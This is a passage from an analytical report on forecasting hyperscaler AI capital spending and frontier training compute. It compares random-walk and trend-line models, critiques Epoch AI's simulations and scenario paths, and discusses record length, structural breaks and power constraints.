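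Farmer and Lafond tested their method on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals. For each possible starting year, they fitted the model to the previous five changes in cost and compared its forecasts with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the theory predicts, once they allowed for good and bad years tending to cluster. This is good evidence for the method, though technology costs are probably easier to forecast than capex, which a few boards of directors can cut within months.

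Their data also provide a rough check on the volatility estimate. Technologies whose costs fell faster also had more variable costs, and the fitted line implies a volatility of about 0.32 for a technology whose log cost changes by 0.396 a year. The capex estimate is 0.307. Spending growth and cost declines are different things, so the match may be luck, but the capex estimate, which comes from four growth rates, is at least not unusual for something changing this fast.

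### A trend line gives narrower intervals

A forecaster could instead fit a straight line to the logarithms of the five totals and treat the departures from it as noise. Both models extrapolate steady exponential growth, so they look alike on a chart. After a bad year, however, spending in a random walk continues from its new, lower level, while in the trend-line model expected spending returns to the line the following year.

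The line fitted to the five totals rises by 0.410 a year and reaches $3.2 trillion in 2030. If the line is treated as known, the 95 percent interval for 2030 is $2.0 trillion to $5.2 trillion. The interval would be just as wide in proportion for 2027 or 2050, because spending in any year differs from the line only by that year's noise. Allowing for errors in estimating the line and the noise widens the 2030 interval to about $0.6 trillion to $18 trillion, still much narrower than the random walk's $0.2 trillion to $58 trillion.

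With a longer record, the difference grows. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, give the forecast variance of a fitted trend line, for T observations and a horizon of h periods, as approximately

noise variance × (1 + 4/T + 12h/T² + 12h²/T³)

With 50 yearly observations and a ten-year horizon, the bracket comes to 1.14, so the forecast is only slightly less certain than if the line were known. The equivalent multiple for a random walk is 12. *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* (Sampson, 1991) showed that both variances eventually grow with the square of the horizon, but for a line fitted to a long record, this growth can take a very long time to appear.

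Choosing a trend line when spending follows a random walk can make a forecaster badly overconfident. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks 100 periods long and fitted trend lines to them. The true spread of the estimated slopes was about 12 times the standard error from the usual regression formula. The opposite mistake is less serious. If the data scatter around a fixed line and the parameters are known, forecasting with a random walk only doubles the average squared error, whatever the horizon.

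No test can determine which model suits AI capex. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their technology series too short for the standard tests, and many of those had 15 or 20 observations. The random walk seems the better default. If investors lose confidence and spending halves, there is no obvious reason to expect it to return to its old path a year later. The trend line also looks too low, giving $619 billion for 2026, well below the actual forecast, and only $930 billion for 2027.

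### What newer figures and other choices change

Less of the 2026 total has to be forecast now than in June. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined October guidance of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion, of which they had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

Oracle's share is harder to estimate because the company forecasts by fiscal year. CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears* reports a spending target of $90 billion to $95 billion for the year to May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Soars 7% After-Hours* splits this into $70 billion of capex and $20 billion to $25 billion of advance payments for components. Adding up Oracle's reported quarters and spreading the rest of its capex target evenly gives about $70 billion for calendar 2026. This brings the five-company total to about $800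 billion, the same as the analysts' total that Mint reported.

The table shows how this update and several other choices affect the forecast for 2030. The last column uses Student's t distribution to account for uncertainty in the estimated parameters.

| Data and model | Drift | Volatility | 2030 median ($ trillion) | 95% interval, shocks only | 95% interval, everything estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
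| Random walk, 2022–2026, June forecast | 0.396 | 0.307 | 3.7 | 1.1 to 12 | 0.2 to 58 |
| The same, with $800 billion in 2026 | 0.410 | 0.326 | 4.1 | 1.2 to 15 | 0.2 to 78 |
| June forecast, all companies on calendar years | 0.390 | 0.276 | 3.6 | 1.2 to 11 | 0.3 to 43 |
| June forecast, starting in 2023 | 0.539 | 0.138 | 6.5 | 3.8 to 11 | 1.1 to 40 |
| Actual totals only, ending in 2025 | 0.300 | 0.293 | 1.7 | 0.5 to 6.2 | 0.02 to 170 |
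| Trend line, 2022–2026, June forecast | 0.410 | 0.245 (noise) | 3.2 | 2.0 to 5.2 | 0.6 to 18 |

Higher spending in 2026 raises the median and widens the interval. The interval widens because the growth rate for 2026 is further above the average, which raises the estimated volatility.

Part of the increase comes from a change of definition. Microsoft's guidance includes new finance leases, and on that basis it spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Wachter and Wachter's series uses Microsoft's cash flow statement, which shows $19.4 billion for the same quarter. But growth is also very fast when the definition stays the same. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that the five companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest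 quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier.

The calendar-year row corrects a mismatch in reporting periods. In Wachter and Wachter's series, Microsoft and Oracle switch from fiscal years to approximate calendar years in 2026, so the last growth rate includes about 18 months of growth for these two companies. Microsoft's and Oracle's quarterly figures imply a five-company total of about $413 billion for calendar 2025 instead of $381 billion, which would lower 2026 growth from 98 percent to 83 percent. Also converting the earlier years, by averaging neighboring fiscal years, lowers the volatility from 0.307 to 0.276. The correction is worth making, but the resulting range is still far too wide to be useful.

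The choice of starting year matters more. Spending was almost flat in 2023, and that year accounts for 65 percent of the squared deviations behind the volatility estimate. A forecaster who starts the data in 2023, on the grounds that the boom had not begun before then, loses the growth rate from 2022 to 2023. The volatility then falls by more than half and the median rises to $6.5 trillion. If the forecaster reports only the shocks-only interval, $3.8 trillion to $11 trillion, the forecast will seem fairly precise, but only because it leaves out the one year without rapid growth.

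Leaving out 2026 has the opposite effect, lowering the median from $3.7 trillion to $1.7 trillion. More than half of the median therefore depends on that one year's total, which was still a forecast when Wachter and Wachter published it.

Another warning sign is that the four growth rates rise every year, which independent draws would do only one time in 24. Growth may be accelerating, or years of high growth may tend to follow each other. Farmer and Lafond extend their formula to allow for correlation between neighboring years. With a correlation of 0.4, the extended formula gives a forecast variance for 2030 that is about 50 percent larger, although they found the formula only approximate for samples this small.

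The model also assumes a bell curve, and four numbers are too few to test that assumption. Nau examined 714 monthly changes in the S&P 500 stock index and found a fall of 24.5 percent in October 1987 and one of 18.6 percent in October 2008. Each fall exceeded four standard deviations, which would happen less than once in 10,000 months under a bell curve. Farmer and Lafond, however, found little sign of such extremes in technology costs. AI capex depends on both technology and financial markets, so either precedent might apply.

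Even intervals from much longer records tend to be too narrow. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* cites tests in which intervals labelled 95 percent contained the outcome only 71 to 87 percent of the time. It lists at least four sources of uncertainty, including random errors, estimated parameters and the choice of model, but most software accounts only for the random errors. The last column of the table also accounts for the estimated parameters, and the differences between the table's rows give some idea of how much uncertainty the choice of model and data adds.

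The random walk is also fitted only to past totals, so it leaves out information that any analyst would use. A forecaster who wants to include that information must do so by judgement. Amazon and Alphabet have both said they will spend more in 2027, and Fitzgerald considers $1 trillion likely for four companies that year. Based on commitments in company filings, Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion for five companies, close to the random walk's median of $1.12 trillion. Investors are less confident. In a Bank of America survey reported by PYMNTS, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months.

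### Epoch AI's 2022 simulation

In 2022, an early simulation by Epoch AI projected the training compute of the largest models up to 2080. It combined fitted growth rates with judgement about when growth would slow. It forecast the number of operations, without separately forecasting spending or the price of computing. It was meant to replace the compute projection in a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who had used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing a transformative AI model might need.

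Epoch AI began with more than a hundred milestone models dating back to 1952. Their training compute doubled about every 20 months before the deep learning era, which Epoch AI dates from 2010, and about every six months since. Its researchers did not expect spending to outpace the economy by so much for long, so each simulated path starts with the six-month doubling time and gradually slows to the 20-month one.

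The computer produced each of 10,000 paths as follows:

1. It drew a random sample of the deep-learning models, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and fitted a growth rate to them.
2. It did the same for the earlier models, then averaged the result with the growth rate implied by a 20-month doubling time.
3. It drew a "reversion date", around which growth would slow.
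4. It blended the two growth rates, giving the fast one less weight as time went on.

Epoch AI based the reversion date on three cases for how quickly computing gets cheaper. In the "bearish" case, computing takes 12 years to become ten times cheaper, and the fast trend lasts about eight more years. In the middle case, the tenfold fall takes seven years and the trend lasts about 12. In the "bullish" case, it takes four years and the trend lasts about 18, helped by specialized chips. Epoch AI weighted these cases 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, which it described as best guesses, and allowed for a range of dates around each one.

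| Year | Median training compute (FLOP) | Published range | Width of range (factors of ten) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 10^25.90 | 10^25.33 to 10^26.14 | 0.8 |
| 2030 | 10^28.67 | 10^26.71 to 10^29.47 | 2.8 |
| 2040 | 10^32.42 | 10^29.27 to 10^34.71 | 5.4 |
| 2050 | 10^35.26 | 10^31.78 to 10^38.86 | 7.1 |
| 2060 | 10^38.10 | 10^34.35 to 10^42.49 | 8.1 |
| 2070 | 10^40.79 | 10^36.83 to 10^45.49 | 8.7 |
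| 2080 | 10^43.32 | 10^39.04 to 10^48.18 | 9.1 |

The random reversion date seems to account for most of the range's width. The range widens by 2.7 orders of magnitude in the 2030s, when some paths have slowed and others have not, but by only about 0.5 in the 2070s. If uncertain growth rates were the main cause, it would widen by about the same amount every decade.

The reversion date also makes the range lopsided at first, because a path can slow down early but can never grow faster than the deep-learning rate it starts with. In 2030, the range extends 2.0 orders of magnitude below the median and 0.8 above. Compute never falls on any path, since both growth rates are positive.

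The three weights matter most at the edges of the forecast range. The bullish case has a weight of 0.05, and if the published range leaves out 2.5 percent of paths at each end, its upper limit in later decades falls near the middle of the bullish paths. Cutting that weight to 0.02 would lower the limit until it fell among the paths from the other cases. The upper limit therefore depends heavily on one guess, and running a million simulations instead of 10,000 would not improve that guess.

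Resampling the models allows for errors in the estimated growth rates, much like the τ²/m term in the random walk's variance. But it treats each model as an independent point scattered around a fixed trend line. If shocks to compute are lasting, as they are in a random walk, this method understates the uncertainty in the growth rate for the same reason that Clements and Hendry's trend lines did. The averaging in the second step narrows the range further, by halving the variation in the logarithm of the slow growth rate. Epoch AI chose to average because the older models gave a much less precise growth rate than its researchers thought justified for such a well-established trend.

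The paths contain no yearly shocks, so they have no equivalent of the τ term. Once the computer has drawn two growth rates and a date, the rest of the path is a smooth curve. Adding yearly shocks as large as those in hyperscaler capex would widen the range by roughly 50 percent in 2025 but only 13 percent in 2030, when uncertainty about the reversion date is much larger.

The function that blends the growth rates does not quite match its description. The weight on the fast rate is

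weight = exp(−½ × (years since 2022 ÷ years from 2022 to the reversion date)²)

At the reversion date, the fraction in the bracket is 1, so this weight is exp(−½), or about 0.61, not one half as Epoch AI states. The weight falls to one half after about 18 percent more time. Compute therefore doubles every 9.6 months at the reversion date, compared with 11 months if the weight were one half.

This seemingly small difference compounds over the years. It raises the eventual level of compute roughly threefold on a path with a reversion date eight years out, and more than tenfold on a path with a reversion date 18 years out. Because the error raises the highest paths more than the lowest ones, it widens the range as well as shifting it upward.

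The printed formula for the paths also wrongly multiplies the current growth rate by the number of years since 2022, as though growth had been that slow from the start. A path with an eight-year reversion date would then reach less than 10^29 FLOP by 2040, whereas the published median is 10^32.42. The published values make sense only if growth accumulates year by year, so the code presumably calculated it that way.

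Converting these operations into dollars requires a further assumption about prices. If price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year from the early-2025 cost of a cluster, and a run lasts 100 days, the 2030 median corresponds to a cluster costing about $130 billion. The published range is about $1.4 billion to $820 billion. Epoch AI called its results "projections, not predictions", and said they showed what would follow if past trends continued, rather than its best overall guess.

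## Is the historical series long enough?

On a log scale, more than half the width of the random walk's 2030 interval comes from having only four growth rates. A longer record would narrow the interval if future spending follows the same process as past spending. Whether it will is hard to judge, and four growth rates provide almost no evidence about it.

### How the interval narrows as the record grows

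Suppose the yearly volatility is 0.3, close to the estimate for hyperscaler capex, and a forecaster wants a 95 percent interval for spending ten years ahead. The interval extends by the same factor above and below the median. If the forecaster has four growth rates to work from, that factor is about 280, so a median of $1 trillion would have an interval of $3.5 billion to $280 trillion.

| Yearly growth rates in the record | When the 2022–2026 capex series will be that long | Factor either way | Factor if the volatility were known exactly |
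|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2026 | 280 | 32 |
| 10 | 2032 | 21 | 14 |
| 50 | 2072 | 8.1 | 7.7 |
| Endless | Never | 6.4 | 6.4 |

Having ten growth rates instead of four helps a great deal. It reduces the variance contributed by error in the drift from 25σ² to 10σ². It also makes the volatility estimate more reliable, which matters even more. Knowing the volatility exactly would cut the factor from 280 to 32 (last column), without any new information about the drift.

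After that, the factor falls slowly, and getting it down to ten takes about 26 growth rates. Ten years of future shocks contribute a variance of 10σ² however long the record is, so the factor would still be 6.4 with an endless record. Even then, a factor of two would require a volatility of 0.11 or less.

These figures assume that each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found that squared forecast errors for technology costs were about twice as large as independent shocks would imply, because good and bad years cluster. With the amount of clustering that best fits those forecast errors, the factor rises from 8 to about 17 for 50 growth rates and from 6.4 to about 12 for an endless record.

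### Why quarterly data hardly help

Splitting four years of data into 16 quarters doesn't make the estimate of the drift more precise. If yearly growth has a variance of σ², quarterly growth has a variance of σ²/4, and the average of 16 quarters has a variance of σ²/64. Converting that average to a yearly drift multiplies it by four and its variance by 16, which gives σ²/4, the same variance as the average of four yearly growth rates. Daily data wouldn't help either, because the average depends only on the first value, the last value and the time between them.

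With a yearly volatility of 0.3, the drift estimated from four years of data has a standard error of 0.15, so a drift estimate of 0.4 is compatible with growth of 11 to 100 percent a year. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for growth in hyperscaler capex, 66 to 78 percent a year, is based on 11 quarters. If capex follows a random walk with that volatility, the same data are compatible with growth of 26 to 135 percent a year.

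Quarterly data can improve the estimate of volatility. Sixteen independent quarterly changes would reduce the ten-year factor from 280 to about 44. But neighboring quarters are unlikely to be independent, since a data center takes many quarters to build and companies set much of their spending a year or more ahead. If spending changes smoothly from quarter to quarter within a single building program, the estimate of volatility could be far too low.

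Some quarterly figures also contain errors unrelated to investment. Epoch AI calculates each company's fourth-quarter figure by subtracting the first three quarters from the annual total, so an error in an earlier quarter reappears in the fourth with the opposite sign.

Müller and Watson (2019), in *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series*, describe the same problem in much longer records. US productivity data from 1948 to 2019 contain 285 quarters but only seven decades, and fewer than three separate 25-year periods. The capex series covers less than half a decade. Müller and Watson warn that using short-run variation to learn about the long run can be seriously misleading unless the two are tightly connected.

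### Where the record starts

Forecasters must also choose which years to include. Starting the five-company series in 2023 instead of 2022 raised the 2030 median from $3.7 trillion to $6.5 trillion. Vanguard has similar figures for hyperscaler capex going back to 2020, so more starting years can be tried. The table shows the results of applying the same random walk to those figures, with $777 billion in 2026.

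| First year | Growth rates | Drift | Volatility | 2030 median ($ trillion) | 95% interval, everything estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 0.347 | 0.243 | 3.1 | 0.6 to 16 |
| 2021 | 5 | 0.356 | 0.271 | 3.2 | 0.4 to 24 |
| 2022 | 4 | 0.397 | 0.295 | 3.8 | 0.3 to 54 |
| 2023 | 3 | 0.539 | 0.089 | 6.7 | 2.1 to 22 |
| 2024 | 2 | 0.585 | 0.056 | 8.1 | 0.7 to 94 |

Using only the three growth rates since 2023 gives a narrower interval than using four, five or six, because those three happen to be similar. A forecaster who starts the series in 2023 would put the chance of spending below $2.1 trillion in 2030 at 2.5 percent. Yet the analysts' consensus that Vanguard reports for that year is about $1.2 trillion, after four nearly flat years from 2027. The analysts may expect spending to stay flat, or they may just be carrying their last detailed estimate forward. Either way, their 2030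 figure is well below the median forecast for every starting year.

The low point in 2023 was mostly due to Amazon, whose capex fell by $11 billion that year in Wachter and Wachter's table, while the other four companies' capex rose by $6 billion. Platformonomics calls the 2023 fall in capex at Amazon's cloud business unprecedented, and reports that this spending then doubled in 2024 and nearly doubled again in 2025. A series that starts in 2023 therefore counts Amazon's recovery as part of the industry's long-run growth.

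The series could reasonably start in either 2022 or 2023. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so 2022 can serve as the last year before the boom, and the change from 2022 to 2023 as the boom's first growth rate. But companies had probably settled much of their 2023 spending before they knew how popular ChatGPT would be, which is a reason to start in 2023. Starting then removes one growth rate, which would have little effect on a forecast based on 50 of them but matters for a forecast based on four.

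### Structural breaks

All of these calculations assume that drift and volatility stay constant. After a structural break, which is a lasting change in the process behind the data, earlier estimates become misleading. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) dates one clear break to between 2010 and 2012, when the doubling time of training compute fell from 20 months to six.

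A forecaster in 2010 would have had nearly 60 years of training-compute data, a long enough record by the usual statistical standards. With a yearly volatility of 0.3, the 95 percent interval for 2020 would have extended by a factor of about eight either way. Even a volatility of 1.0 would have given a factor of only about 950. Ten years of growth at the new rate would put compute about 16,000 times above the old trend, far outside both intervals.

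Trends are also hard to measure while they are new. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated from about 15 models that training compute had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012. Epoch AI used about ten times as many models and found a doubling time closer to six months. After five years, projections from the two estimates differ by a factor of about 200.

Epoch AI proposed another break in 2015 or 2016, when a few large companies began training much bigger models whose compute doubled only about every ten months. It acknowledged that the evidence for a separate trend was ambiguous. It later estimated that the compute used to train frontier models grows by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months, so the slower trend doesn't seem to have lasted.

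Hyperscaler capex may have had a structural break between 2022 and 2024. Vanguard's figures give log growth rates of 0.30, 0.19 and −0.03 for 2021 to 2023, and 0.45, 0.55 and 0.62 for 2024 to 2026. If the six rates were in random order, the three highest would come last one time in 20. That would be moderate evidence for a break if the date had been chosen in advance, but it is weaker evidence for a break in 2023, because anyone who chooses that date has already seen the figures.

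A forecaster who accepts the break has to discard the earlier data, leaving only three growth rates. At a volatility of 0.3, the ten-year factor then rises from 280 to about 4,900. Keeping the older data gives a narrower interval, but it may describe a process that has ended.

One clear break in the growth trend in 70 years of training-compute data suggests a 13 percent chance of another in any ten years. But that estimate rests on a single event, so its 95 percent interval runs from 0.4 to 55 percent. A single break also gives no indication of whether the next would speed growth up or slow it down.

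### One boom without a bust

The existing totals reveal little about how the boom will end, which is the most important missing information. For example, three simple curves all pass through Wachter and Wachter's totals for 2022 and 2026. One grows exponentially, one is S-shaped and levels off at $3 trillion a year, and one peaks in 2029 and then falls as fast as it rose.

| Capex in $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
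|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 150 | 226 | 381 | | |
| Exponential | 230 | 342 | 508 | 3,680 | 26,600 |
| S-shaped | 237 | 358 | 527 | 2,030 | 2,860 |
| Boom and bust | 259 | 401 | 572 | 1,040 | 260 |

None of the curves fits well, because growth has sped up every year. If yearly shocks have a volatility of 0.3, the data are about 1.3 times as likely under the exponential curve as under the S-shaped curve, and about three times as likely as under the boom-and-bust curve. A forecaster who started with equal odds on the exponential and boom-and-bust curves would still give the bust about a one in four chance, even though the two curves differ by a factor of 100 by 2035.

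The ceiling on the S-shaped curve is no easier to estimate, because a series contains little information about its ceiling until growth has clearly begun to slow. Raising the ceiling from $3 trillion to $10 trillion changes the fitted values for 2023 to 2025 by at most about 3 percent but raises projected spending in 2035 from $2.9 trillion to $7.7 trillion.

Counting years without a crash doesn't help much either, because there were only four from 2023 to 2026. A run of four such years would happen about 81 percent of the time if the chance of a crash were 5 percent a year, and about 6 percent of the time if it were 50 percent. Over ten years, the lower rate means a 40 percent chance of at least one crash, while the higher rate makes a crash almost certain.

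The random walk's one-in-40 chance that spending at least halves in 2027 doesn't fill this gap. That estimate depends on an assumed bell curve and on how much growth varied across four years, one flat and three very good. If crashes have different causes from ordinary variation in growth, such as lenders withdrawing from a whole industry at once, the variation across those years is little guide to how likely a crash is.

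### What tests of long-horizon forecasts have found

Economists have studied similar problems in much longer series. Müller and Watson (2016), in *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions*, forecast average growth over the next 10 to 75 years, mostly from quarterly US data that begin in 1947. They reduce more than 260 quarters to the overall average and 12 other numbers, each measuring a slow swing of a particular length. They discard the faster movements as a poor guide to the long run. Because 12 numbers are too few to determine how long shocks last, their method also allows for uncertainty about that.

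The resulting intervals are still useful. For growth in US output per person over the 25 years from 2014, one version of the method gives a 90 percent interval of 0.7 to 3.0 percent a year. A more cautious version, designed to work whether shocks fade or persist, gives −0.3 to 3.0 percent. Müller and Watson conclude that informative probability statements about the distant future are possible even after allowing for many kinds of instability.

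Müller and Watson also tested the method on simulated series with breaks like those in the postwar US economy. The cautious 90 percent intervals contained the outcome between 79 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the type of break. That is reassuring for breaks of a familiar size, but they note that a large enough break after the record ends can cause any method to fail.

Their example is a forecast made in 1946. Yearly growth in US output per person had a standard deviation of 7.8 percent from 1901 to 1946 but only 2.4 percent from 1947 to 2014. Data up to 1946 give a 67 percent interval of 0.1 to 3.7 percent for average growth over the next 46 years, which turned out to be 2.1 percent. With the postwar volatility, the interval would have been 1.3 to 2.4 percent. The 1946 interval was too wide because volatility later fell. A forecaster who estimates volatility in a calm period that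 is followed by a turbulent one would get an interval that is too narrow.

The accuracy of a forecast interval can depend heavily on how long shocks are assumed to last. In another test, Müller and Watson used 260 days of short-term interest rates to forecast the average over the next 130 days, and repeated this across six decades. A model in which rates soon return to a fixed average gave 90 percent intervals that contained the outcome only 24 percent of the time. Intervals from the cautious version of their own method contained it 85 percent of the time. Forecasters of AI capex make a similar assumption about shocks when they choose between a random walk and a trend line.

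Lunsford and West (2024) ran the broadest check on real data in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*. They collected 136 series of about 150 years each, covering ten variables, such as output growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. Starting with the first 48 years of each series, they used six simple models to forecast averages over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the forecasts.

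For variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth in output per person, one of the best models made each year's value depend partly on the previous year's. Its 68 percent intervals should have contained the outcome 68 percent of the time. Half of its actual rates were between 61 and 80 percent at ten years, and between 53 and 78 percent at 25 years. None of the six models worked well at 50 years, which is about as long as the shortest records behind the forecasts.

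The six models also included the random walk with drift, since a random walk in log output is the same as independent yearly growth rates. Lunsford and West do not list it among the models that were reasonably accurate for such variables, even at ten years. This is probably because it ignores that good and bad years tend to cluster, as Farmer and Lafond found for technology costs.

In these tests, forecasts worked only at horizons up to about half the length of the record. By that standard, four years of capex growth would support a forecast at most about two years ahead. The comparison is rough, because AI spending may be more or less stable than national output, but a forecast for 2036 would have a horizon two and a half times as long as the record.

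Even a century of data leaves growth over the next century very uncertain. In *Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) compared a survey of experts with a statistical method like Müller and Watson's. Their median estimate was that world output per person would grow 2.1 percent a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Growth within one standard deviation of the median would put output per person in 2100 at about 2.4 to 17 times its 2010 level. Both methods gave much more uncertainty than studies of climate damage had assumed.

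In the survey, which Christensen (2015) describes in an earlier presentation, each expert gave five percentiles for future growth, and Christensen fitted a bell curve to each set of answers before combining them. Different ways of combining the experts gave standard deviations between 1.15 and 1.17 points, which shows only that the choice of method mattered little. Lunsford and West point out that Christensen and colleagues did not test their measures of uncertainty against outcomes.

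Farmer and Lafond provide the best evidence for forecasting from a short record, because their error formula remained accurate even at horizons four times as long as the records behind the forecasts. An interval based on a few growth rates can therefore reflect the real uncertainty, although it will be extremely wide. The $0.2 trillion to $58 trillion interval for capex in 2030 may do so too, if capex behaves like the technologies they studied.

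They also found that forecasts improved as the record grew from 4 changes to 16, roughly as theory predicts for an unchanging process. Their sample included several clear structural breaks, but these were not large or frequent enough to spoil the forecasts overall. Beyond about 11 years, however, costs tended to fall more slowly than predicted. If spending booms also slow with age, a forecast that assumes constant drift would put the median for AI capex too high at long horizons.

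### Can other records fill the gap?

A forecaster could get the missing information from other records, but only if the process that generated them is similar to the one behind AI spending, with similar drift and volatility. Computing investment has a record going back to the 1950s, many other technologies have grown fast for decades, and some investment booms have already ended. With 65 growth rates instead of four, the ten-year factor would be about 7.7 instead of 280.

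Older computing data do not seem to meet this condition. Before 2010, training compute doubled at about the pace of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, so researchers were probably spending similar amounts on their largest models each year. Decades of roughly constant research budgets are a poor guide to how quickly five of the world's largest companies will increase their spending.

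Total US investment in computers is closer to what forecasters want because it measures spending, but for most of its history that spending went to machines for offices and ordinary data processing. Simply adding the older years would make them determine the forecast. Suppose the logarithm of computer investment rose by 0.1 a year for 60 years. Pooling those years with the four from the boom gives a drift of 0.12, and the 2030 median for hyperscaler capex falls from $3.7 trillion to $1.2 trillion. The interval also narrows, but only because the forecaster has assumed that the boom years are unusually good years from the same process as the earlier ones.

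Lunsford and West's results give some support for using long records. Their series run through the Great Depression and the Second World War, and simple models with constant parameters still worked reasonably well up to 25 years ahead. National output, however, covers thousands of industries, so a boom in one can offset a slump in another. Much less of this offsetting happens in the capex of five companies that are all building data centers for the same purpose.

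Pooling many technologies avoids relying on one long history, but it does not show how fast costs fall for a technology outside the pool. Farmer and Lafond assumed that all 53 technologies follow the same kind of random walk, each with its own drift and volatility. Drift, the average yearly fall in log cost, ranged from 0.01 for carbon black to 0.84 for DNA sequencing, and volatility ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. Pooling did show how forecast errors grow with the horizon and how strongly neighboring years are related.

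A pool of technologies can help estimate volatility, because technologies with similar drifts tend to have similar volatilities. If a forecaster trusts that pattern enough to treat the volatility of AI capex as known, the ten-year factor falls from 280 to about 32. This is probably the pool's most useful contribution, but it requires spending to behave like costs.

The choice of technologies also affects what can be learned from the pooled data. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. One was nuclear power, whose log cost rose by 0.13 a year. A forecaster in the 1960s could not have known to leave it out. Of the 53 that remained, 39 were chemicals and metals, and the chemical data come from a book published in 1972, so many of the records cover the same favorable period. Farmer and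 Lafond report that removing various technologies made little difference to their basic results. That is a good sign for the error formula, but their sample still contains only technologies whose costs fell.

Of these sources, only past investment booms show how a boom ends. Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compares the AI buildout with the US telecom boom of the 1990s and the housing boom of the 2000s. He argues that a boom that builds quickly can unwind at a similar pace. His housing figures suggest that the decline can be even faster than the rise. Housing investment rose by 0.5 percentage points of GDP a year at its fastest, but fell by more than a point a year from early 2006 to the end of 2008.

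Two booms, housing and telecoms, are too few to estimate a probability from, and they may not be comparable to AI or to each other. By Slok's measure, the data-center buildout is adding about 0.85 points of GDP a year, compared with 0.5 for housing and 0.15 for telecoms at their fastest, so AI is outside the range of the sample. Households financed much of the housing boom with mortgages, whereas the hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centers out of cash flow, although they are borrowing more.

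Telecoms and housing are also famous because they ended badly. A fair sample would include every investment boom that reached a certain speed or size, even those that never ended in a bust. If roughly half of such booms crash within ten years, a forecaster would need about 25 of them to estimate that share with a standard error of 10 percentage points. The booms would also have to be independent, but those in the same country and decade often share lenders, interest rates and recessions.

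## How are high, medium and low projections built?

A scenario projection doesn't require a long record. Most of the work is finding assumptions that are possible and consistent with each other. Modellers of AI compute have mostly done this in one of two ways. Epoch AI took the trend in the cost of the largest training cluster and worked out three ways it could continue. The finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh took the data centers that developers plan to build and multiplied their total capacity by the cost per unit of capacity.

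### Epoch AI's three paths

All three paths start from about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, close to the estimated $4 billion cost of the Memphis cluster where xAI trained its Grok-3 model. The figures cover chips, servers, switches and cables, but not buildings or power supply.

In the low case, AI progress disappoints within two years. Developers finish the clusters they have under construction and then stop scaling up, so the largest cluster of 2030 costs $30 billion. Epoch AI estimated the size of the unfinished clusters from announced projects. One of these projects, with 400,000 Nvidia chips, was due by mid-2026 and would cost about $17 billion at $3 million per 72-chip server.

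In the medium case, the cost grows about threefold a year and reaches $200 billion. Epoch AI's researchers expected this growth to last until 2030 because AI revenue had been growing at a similar pace. After that, shortages of power and chips slow growth to 20 percent a year.

The high case reaches $1 trillion. It assumes that investors become convinced AI will soon automate much of the economy and bring in trillions of dollars of revenue within a decade. It also assumes that developers avoid permitting delays and build faster than expected. Epoch AI points to the precedent of a US executive order that opened federal land to AI data centers.

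The researchers also compared the paths with forecasts by 13 colleagues. The rough agreement between them is weaker support than 13 unconnected forecasters would provide, since colleagues tend to know the same trends and share views. Staff judgement also directly affected the high case, because the researchers set one of its inputs, the share of models that come close to the largest one, mainly to match a staff forecast from July 2024.

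Epoch AI describes the medium case as a continuation of the historical trend, but its endpoints imply slower growth. Without rounding, the trend in hardware cost is 3.13-fold growth a year, which would turn $3 billion into about $900 billion in five years. The medium case reaches $200 billion, which takes only 2.3-fold growth a year. The researchers' first version reached roughly $300 billion, close to the $288 billion that four years of trend growth would give, so they may have dated the start or end of the path differently. Counted over five years, training compute in the published medium case grows 3.4-fold a year, well below the historical 4.6-fold.

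### The check against power supply

In the first versions, the largest cluster of 2030 cost roughly $300 billion in the medium case and $2 trillion in the high case. The researchers then estimated how much electricity these projections would require. They added up the projected operations for every notable model in 2030, calculated how many leading chips could perform them if they ran all year, and multiplied by the power per chip. In the medium case, all the training runs together use about five times as much compute as the largest one.

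After the cuts, training needs about 50 gigawatts (GW) in the medium case and 700 GW in the high case. If power demand is proportional to the cost of the largest cluster, training would have needed about 75 GW and 1,400 GW in the first versions.

AI data centers worldwide had about 11 GW of capacity in 2024, and Epoch AI expected about 100 GW by 2030. The medium case therefore leaves half of the expected power for research and for running finished models. The high case's 700 GW is about equal to the highest estimate of total AI power demand that Epoch AI found in a report by the research organization RAND, so training would have to use nearly all of that power. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

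If training could use only half of that power, as in the medium case, the largest cluster would cost about $500 billion. Even that may be too much, because it would imply about 350 GW for training alone, which is above the range of 45 to 327 GW that Epoch AI gives for RAND's 2030 forecasts.

### Investment and the 80 percent intervals

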